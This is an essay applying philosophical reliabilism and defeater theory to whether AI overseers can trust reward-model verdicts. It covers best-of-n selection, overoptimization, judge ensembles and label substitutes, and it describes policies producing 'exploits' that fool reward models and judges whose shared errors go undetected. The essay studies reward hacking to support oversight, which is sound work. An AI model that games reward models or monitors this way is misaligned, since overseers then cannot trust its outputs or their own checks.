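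One can also test the reply directly by keeping the class and its success rate fixed and changing something else. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in a patient called Truetemp, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and never checks. Beddor discusses this case together with Laurence BonJour's Norman, a perfectly accurate clairvoyant with no evidence that he has the power. Both men use reliable processes, but many philosophers deny that their beliefs are justified.

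An overseer could be in the same position. Suppose her screen puts a blue border around every answer that passes, and she believes those answers are good without knowing what the border means. Over unselected answers, she and a colleague who knows about the reward model and its test are both right 98.4% of the time, but only the colleague's verdict seems warranted.

Goldman responds that Norman has evidence against his own belief, because if he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed signs of it by now. Beddor tests this explanation with a clairvoyant baby who has had no chance to look for such signs, and is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified. Unlike the baby, the blue-border overseer knows that coloured borders usually have nothing to do with whether a text is correct. If Goldman's explanation is right, reliability is enough to warrant a belief when the believer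 has no evidence against it, and reliabilists need to explain how such evidence removes warrant.

### Learning about the selection

A defeater is information that removes the warrant of a belief. Suppose an overseer accepts an answer and the developer then tells her that it was the best of a hundred. In the 1,000-response example, only 36.6% of such answers are good, so if she knows roughly how the reward model fails, she should give up her verdict. Learning that an answer was selected is not always a defeater. With best-of-5, 95.1% of her verdicts would still be true, and if the reward model erred only by giving good answers low scores, every passing answer would be good with or without selection.

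Simple reliabilism has difficulty with defeaters that are false. In Beddor's example, Dina sees a red sculpture in a gallery, and a staff member mistakenly tells her that it is white and lit by red lights. Dina's eyesight is as reliable as before, but she is no longer justified in believing that the sculpture is red. Similarly, the developer might tell the overseer that an answer was selected as the best of 100 when the system had generated only one. Her method would still be 98.4% reliable for answers like this one, yet she should no longer rely on it.

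Goldman adds a condition to reliabilism: a belief loses its justification if the person could have used another reliable process that would have made her give it up. Such a process was available to the overseer, who could have reasoned from the developer's message to the conclusion that the score was untrustworthy. Goldman does not count gathering new evidence as such a process, so an overseer who could have asked about selection but never did has no defeater on his account.

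Beddor raises two problems for Goldman's condition. First, suppose the gallery's curator tells Dina that the staff member has confused two exhibits. Her original belief should regain some justification, but Goldman's condition still implies that it is defeated, because believing the staff member is still a generally reliable process that she could use. Second, a process can be reliable without giving a person any reason to use it. Beddor imagines someone who looks at a tree and is good at predicting what advice a famous sceptic would give him. If he made the prediction, he would stop believing that the tree is there, so Goldman's condition implies that his belief is unjustified, although he is looking straight at the tree. One could require that he *should* have used the other process, but this "should" is an epistemic notion that reliabilism was meant to explain.

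Another approach, process-switching, treats defeat as a case of the generality problem. When the overseer reads the developer's message, her process changes from "believing a passing score" to "believing a passing score while ignoring a message about selection". Suppose such messages are correct for nine in ten of the answers that overseers accept. The success rate for this type of process is then 0.9 × 36.6% + 0.1 × 98.4%, or 42.8%. Process-switching therefore explains why even a false message removes her warrant, without a separate condition about defeaters.

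However, this explanation works only if ignoring the message is part of the process type. Beddor points out that people would ordinarily describe Dina's process as just vision. A rule that picks out process types by their causes may also leave out the ignored message, because failing to respond may not count as a cause. It also isn't obvious that ignoring a defeater always makes a process unreliable. If this developer's messages were nearly always wrong, ignoring them would be reliable, even for an overseer who had every reason to trust him. How well the approach explains defeat therefore depends on how well the reliabilist can choose the process type.

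An overseer who never hears about the selection has no such defeater. If the relevant class consists of selected answers, her verdict is still unwarranted, though she may be blameless. Beddor compares such believers to a driver who does 61 miles per hour in a 60 zone because his speedometer has just broken and shows 59. The driver is speeding but has a good excuse. Beddor doubts that having an excuse fully explains such cases, because someone with thoroughly misleading experience seems to believe what she should. Unlike the victim of a perfect illusion, the overseer can suspend judgment and ask how the answer reached her.

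### Combining reliability with evidence

Beddor thinks reliabilists should make justification depend on a person's total evidence and explain evidence itself in terms of reliability. He proposes two ways to do this.

In the first, a state such as a visual experience gives someone a reason to believe something if she has a reliable process that would lead from that state to the belief. One belief can also give her a reason for another if she has a conditionally reliable process for inferring the second from the first. Following the philosopher John Pollock, Beddor treats defeaters as further reasons. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the original reason does not indicate the truth. The developer's message about best-of-100 undercuts the score. It may also rebut the verdict, since 63.4% of such answers are bad.

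Pollock settles conflicts between reasons in levels. At level 0, every reason is "in". At each later level, a reason is in unless a reason that was in at the previous level defeats it. A reason is ultimately undefeated if it stays in from some level onwards. Suppose the overseer reads the developer's message and then finds a system log showing that no selection took place.

| Level | Passing score | Message about selection | System log |
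|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | in | in |
| 1 | out | out | in |
| 2 and above | in | out | in |

The log defeats the message, so the score again supports the verdict. Goldman's condition failed to give this result in the gallery case. The account also handles the sceptic, because a prediction of what he would advise is not a reason to think that the tree is absent or that eyesight is misleading.

Beddor's second proposal concerns degrees of belief, or credences, which he also discusses in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*. Credences can be more or less accurate, though they are not true or false. On one common measure, the Brier score, a credence c has an accuracy of 1 − (1 − c)² if the claim is true and 1 − c² if it is false. The proposal requires that a person's initial credences come from a process that tends to produce accurate ones, and that she revise them by a reliable method. The standard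 method is conditionalization, which replaces her credence in a claim with her earlier credence in it given the new evidence.

This means that the overseer loses accuracy if she ignores a defeater. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.984 that a passing answer is good, and then learns that each of her answers is the best of a hundred. Her average accuracy on these answers is 0.39 if she keeps her old credence and 0.77 if she lowers it to 0.366.

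Beddor cites a proof by Briggs and Pettigrew that for every plan that does not use conditionalization, some conditionalizing plan is more accurate whatever the world is like. The proof adds the accuracy of the credences before the new evidence to the accuracy of those after it. If only the later credences count, the result no longer holds, and Beddor leaves open which measure is right. He also recognizes that people cannot conditionalize perfectly, and suggests that justification may require the most reliable process a person is able to use.

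These proposals handle defeat better than simple reliabilism, but they don't specify which class of cases to use. A passing score counts as a reason only if believing it is a reliable process, and Beddor says that how to describe such processes depends on how the generality problem is solved. In the version with credences, someone must still decide which situations to include when averaging the credences' accuracy. If those situations contain only unselected answers, an overseer who has heard nothing about selection would start with a justified credence of 0.984, but not if they contain mostly selected ones.

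### A problem for every theory

Beddor agrees with Comesaña that evidentialists face the generality problem too. Suppose all the clues the detective Hercule Poirot has found point to the groundskeeper. He believes the groundskeeper is guilty, but only because he consulted a ouija board. His evidence supports the belief, yet he does not hold it in a justified way. To explain this, an evidentialist must say what Poirot based his belief on, and a basis can be described in as many ways as a process can. Smith's basis for her belief about the maple could be described as a visual experience, a visual experience in good light, or an experience of leaves with a particular shape.

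The philosopher Michael Bishop used cases close to the overseer's to argue in 2010 that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Any such theory should allow someone to justify a belief by pointing out that she reached it with a method she knows to be highly reliable. But her reasoning also belongs to many other types with different success rates, so the theory has to explain why the rate she cites is the relevant one.

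Conee replied in 2013 that evidentialism can account for Bishop's cases without choosing a process type. Evidentialists hold that whether a person's belief is justified depends on whether everything she knows, including any success rates, supports it. They can therefore weigh several rates together as evidence, whereas reliabilists need one class because their theory derives justification from its success rate.

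This helps an overseer who cites test results, because she does not have to prove that her answer belongs to exactly one class. If she knows the success rates for single responses and for best-of-100 but not which method the system used, she can weight each rate by how likely she thinks that method is. With a one-in-ten chance of best-of-100, her credence that the answer is good is 92.2%, and with an even chance it is 67.5%.

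But she cannot learn from Conee's reply how likely selection was, or which other differences between her answer and the test answers she should take into account. Besides knowing that the reward model judged 99% of the test answers correctly, she needs a reason to think that her answer resembles them in whatever affects the model's errors. The evidentialist can say that her total evidence either supports this or doesn't, without giving a general method for finding out which. Her difficulty is then closer to the reference class problem than to the problem of choosing a process type. The test results cannot resolve it, because they would have been the same whether the system later generated one response to her question or a hundred.

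## What an overseer can measure and claim

The overseer cannot tell from the statement "this reward model is 99% accurate" whether the figure applies to her answer. To complete the claim, the developers would have to state which prompts they used, where the outputs came from, how strongly the outputs were selected by score (if at all), how correctness was judged, and when the test was run. The date identifies the versions of the reward model and the policy, either of which may have changed since.

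Suppose she asks for these details and finds out the same things about her own answer.

| Detail | The 10,000 test answers | The overseer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A random sample of users' questions | Whether a hospital can switch to a new dosing program |
| Source | The policy before reinforcement learning | The policy after reinforcement learning |
| Selection | None (one response per prompt) | Best of 100 |
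| Standard | Experts' verdicts | Experts' verdicts, but no expert has given one |
| Date | January | June |

The developers can now state their full claim, which is that in January the reward model correctly classified 9,900 of 10,000 answers to a random sample of users' questions. The policy wrote one answer to each question before undergoing reinforcement learning, and experts decided which answers were good. The developers should also report the success rate among passing answers, which is 98.4% if the proportions match those in the 1,000-response example.

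Other people can check this claim by repeating the test. The claim also lets the overseer see that her answer differs from the test answers in almost every respect. Each of the five details can change the success rate, and developers can establish each one before anybody knows whether a particular answer is good. They cannot do this for features such as "exploit", which made Beebe's rule collapse. The five details still do not settle which class of cases determines the overseer's warrant.

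### How many labels a claim requires

Developers can measure the success rate of best-of-100 directly. For each of 300 prompts, the system generates 100 responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Experts label only the returned responses, so they label 300 responses instead of 30,000.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in m independent answers is (1 − p)^m. With p at 1% and m at 300, this is 4.9%. An error rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so developers who find no errors can claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. In general, the upper limit after a clean result is:

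p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3/m

If the developers find no errors in 59 answers, they can claim an error rate below 5%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they would need 2,995 answers with no errors. A single error among the 300 answers raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and with one error the developers would need 473 labels in total to claim 1%.

Labels on unselected answers are much less efficient for this purpose. Using the n-fold bound to show that best-of-100 has an error rate below 1% requires a held-out error rate below one in 10,000, and establishing that takes about 30,000 labels without an error. Serious failures show up much sooner in selected answers. In the 1,000-response example, 63.4% of best-of-100 answers are exploits, so the chance that ten labeled winners include no exploits is about one in 23,000.

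The calculation assumes that the developers chose the reward model before the test. If they test twenty reward models that each have a 1% error rate, using 300 new answers for each, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes no errors. The prompts must also be a random sample of those the claim covers. Since errors can be concentrated on a few kinds of prompt, a hospital that wants a claim about dosing software needs 300 labeled answers on that subject.

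### Fresh labels and retraining

Developers can keep a test up to date during reinforcement learning by labeling new outputs. This takes little work when a program can check the answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a test with a policy of 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers compared the reward model's scores with an answer key for all 25,600 responses in each training run. The scores were probabilities of being correct, and they differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for another reward model built on the same language model. The first reward model's average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

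This result covers only the policy's ordinary outputs during those runs, on questions with an answer key. Extending it to the best of a hundred responses from the final policy would require separate labels.

Developers can also train the reward model on fresh labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter policy write sixteen responses to each prompt, then requested a comparison of the two whose relative quality the reward model was least certain about. They estimated this uncertainty from a hundred slightly different versions of the reward model's final layers, and updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy did as well as one trained in the ordinary way with 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs.

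A larger reward model simulated the human choices, and Asghari and colleagues measured how often the policy's responses won but did not measure how often the reward model was right. Fresh labels were also only one of several changes. For example, the researchers added a small positive constant to every training signal, which prevented the collapse that occurred in earlier methods of this kind after a period of training. The experiment is evidence that fresh labels can help produce a better policy, but an overseer would still need to test the reward model separately.

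Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model in four rounds rather than updating it continuously. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them. The most successful version trained a new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far, then trained the policy again from its original starting point. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from that point, while in the fourth it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. A policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover when the researchers continued training it instead of starting again.

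Retraining brings the reward model's training data closer to the outputs it will score, but the data still lag by one policy. For example, the newest examples used to train the fourth reward model come from the third policy, but that model then scores outputs from the fourth. Developers can make a claim about the fourth policy only after they have labeled some of its outputs.

If fresh labels are too expensive, developers can give old ones new weights. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained a reward model on its original comparisons, weighting each pair of responses a and b by how much more likely the current policy was to write them:

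weight = (π_now(a) × π_now(b)) / (π_start(a) × π_start(b))

Here π_now and π_start are the probabilities under the current and starting policies. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold model rated the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training.

However, the researchers flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. The reweighting was slight, so other changes may explain much of the gain. Even full weights cannot add judgments about responses missing from the old data. If the starting policy writes an exploit once in a million responses, a set of 50,000 pairs will probably contain no example of it, however often the current policy writes it.

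### Limits on how far the policy moves

Another change was to the KL penalty, which usually keeps a policy close to its starting point, where the reward model's training data came from. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they instead measured drift from the most recent policy, which allowed the policy to move further in total. In single-run comparisons, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The usual penalty had apparently prevented some real improvement.

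A weak penalty can also be harmful. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and the policy improved much less as a result.

A limit on how far a policy can move from its starting point helps determine which outputs an overseer will receive. If developers label outputs from a policy 10 nats from its starting point and then stop training, the success rate they measure applies to that policy, but it may not apply to another policy at the same distance.

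### Several reward models

Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of only 0.01 when they combined five reward models. The five models learned from the same labels but had different random starting values in their final layers and saw the data in a different order. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. An exploit that fools only one model gains little when the lowest score is used or disagreement is penalized.

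With best-of-n up to n = 12,500 and a quarter of the labels reversed, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over single reward models. With correct labels, they raised it by about 30%. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization when labels were wrong, but the two more cautious rules did not.

The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse an ensemble of J judges whose errors all have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is:

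σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of four judges cuts the error variance to a quarter of one judge's if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it at all if their errors are identical. In one experiment, the errors of four language-model judges were so similar that the four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. That works out to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. However, the researchers used another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, and random errors in those scores look like errors that all four judges share, so the real number may be higher than 1.5.

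Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect shared errors from the judges' scores alone. If all four judges score an answer one point too high, their scores are the same as those accurate judges would give an answer that is one point better. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

One study tested five judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem. Averaging the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores did clearly better. Using the five judges together raised the share of correct selections by about 3 percentage points compared with single judges.

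*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging reward models helps. If a reward model is close enough to the true reward, improvements in its score carry over to the true reward, and averaging several models can bring the combined score closer to the true reward. But the theorem defines closeness on the base model's outputs, before any optimization. An ensemble is in effect a new reward model, so its developers have to test it on the outputs it selects.

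A guarantee that covers many search sizes requires far more data than a test at one size. Afrin and Shihab derive such a guarantee for the error in an ensemble's score, but with 80 pairs of labeled answers the result was too weak to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs. A hospital that always uses best-of-100 only has to test that size, so the 300 labels calculated earlier are enough.

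### The driver and her fuel gauge

During reinforcement learning, developers can watch the reward model's average score rise. Treating this rise as evidence that the reward model works would be similar to a mistake the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described in 2000. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has no independent reason to trust it. Like the person who trusts a device's display in Weatherson's example, she concludes from each reading that the gauge was accurate on that occasion. After many readings, she infers that it is generally reliable.

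If the gauge works, simple reliabilism again seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, although she has never checked the tank. An overseer could misuse the sample-size calculation in the same way. She could accept 300 high-scoring answers, count each as good because of its score, and report an error rate below 1% even if the reward model were worthless.

Several philosophers object that Roxanne is conducting a "no-lose investigation", which could never count against the hypothesis it is meant to test. Weisberg offers another diagnosis, which he calls epistemic feedback. The gauge's readings alone do not make its reliability more probable. They would if combined with facts about how much fuel was in the tank, but Roxanne's beliefs about the tank came from the gauge, so those beliefs add no independent evidence.

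The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the believer has a reason to trust it. Theories that rule this out risk far-reaching scepticism, because people would need to establish that their senses are reliable before learning anything from them.

A rising score is poor evidence that a reward model is reliable, because training raises the score either way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that even with several models evaluating the answers, accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first and then fell, while the combined score kept rising.

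Developers can use a reward model's own scores to improve it, provided they test it in some other way. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updated a reward model using its scores on a policy's outputs, then evaluated it on six benchmarks where it could have done badly. Some checks that need no labels can also expose a reward model's errors. If rewording an answer without changing its content greatly changes the score, at least one of the two scores is misleading. But a reward model can be consistently wrong, so passing this check doesn't show that it is reliable.

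### Substitutes for correct labels

Measuring reliability on selected outputs requires someone who knows which of them are good. Nobody on the overseer's staff could check her answer in time, but if experts elsewhere could check such answers in a few weeks, the hospital can pay them to label a sample. If no one can judge such answers, the developers need a substitute for correct labels, and each substitute changes the class of cases being measured.

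Overseers can use tasks whose answers are already known. The hospital could collect older dosing programs whose faults have since been found, have the policy analyse them, and check whether the answers that win best-of-100 identify the faults. This test keeps the subject and the selection method the same. However, it includes only faults that somebody has found, and the reward model may do worse on subtler ones. The policy's training data may also have described the older programs, which would make its answers unusually good.

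Developers can instead use a stronger language model to label the answers. Suppose this judge mislabels 5% of them. If its mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, even a perfect reward model will appear to misjudge 15 of 300 answers, so the developers cannot establish an error rate below 1%. If the judge accepts the same exploits as the reward model, the two could agree on all 300 answers while misjudging many of them. In either case, the developers should report the result as agreement with that judge.

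Comparing two judges can reveal errors in their scores but may not correct them. Afrin and Shihab compared judges from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The judges tended to rank the open-ended answers in opposite orders, so they cannot both have been good guides to quality. Afrin and Shihab show how to use a second judge to remove the effect of random errors in the first, but the method requires the two judges' errors to be unrelated. They think this assumption is most credible when one judge is an exact check, such as an answer key, which open-ended questions lack.

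Developers could also correct for evaluators' mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluators believed they saw. If developers know that an evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat her approval as approval of grasping. The paper proves that this can recover what a person values under certain conditions, but it does not test the method on real feedback. For the dosing program, developers would need to know which faults the evaluators had overlooked, and finding that out may be as hard as checking the answer.

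Developers can also restrict the labels to easier cases that people can judge, and hope that the reward model's accuracy carries over to harder ones. Lang and Forré cite three studies from 2024 that take this approach. Clymer, Baker and colleagues had already tested this kind of carryover in 2023, in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, by training reward models on one kind of task and testing them on another. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on easy visual puzzles chose the better answer on much harder ones 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After training on Python programming, it reached 84% on questions about American history.

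Clymer and colleagues warn that such results are misleading. The reward models tended to prefer text that resembled ordinary internet writing, and that text was usually the better answer. When a prompt offered $100 for a wrong answer, the models often failed to prefer the right one. The researchers built a benchmark from fifteen of the most difficult changes of task. Even techniques that did better than ordinary training were close to chance or worse on six of them.

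They propose predicting how a reward model will do on tasks nobody can check from how it does on similar changes of task that people can check. The hospital could train a reward model on answers that its junior staff can judge and test it on answers that only senior experts can judge. If the model does well, this is some evidence that its accuracy will carry over from answers the experts can judge to answers they cannot. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the two steps are alike in what affects the model's errors. The generality problem then applies to changes of task, since the same step could be described as an increase in difficulty, like the one between the puzzles, or as a change of subject, like the one from Python to history.
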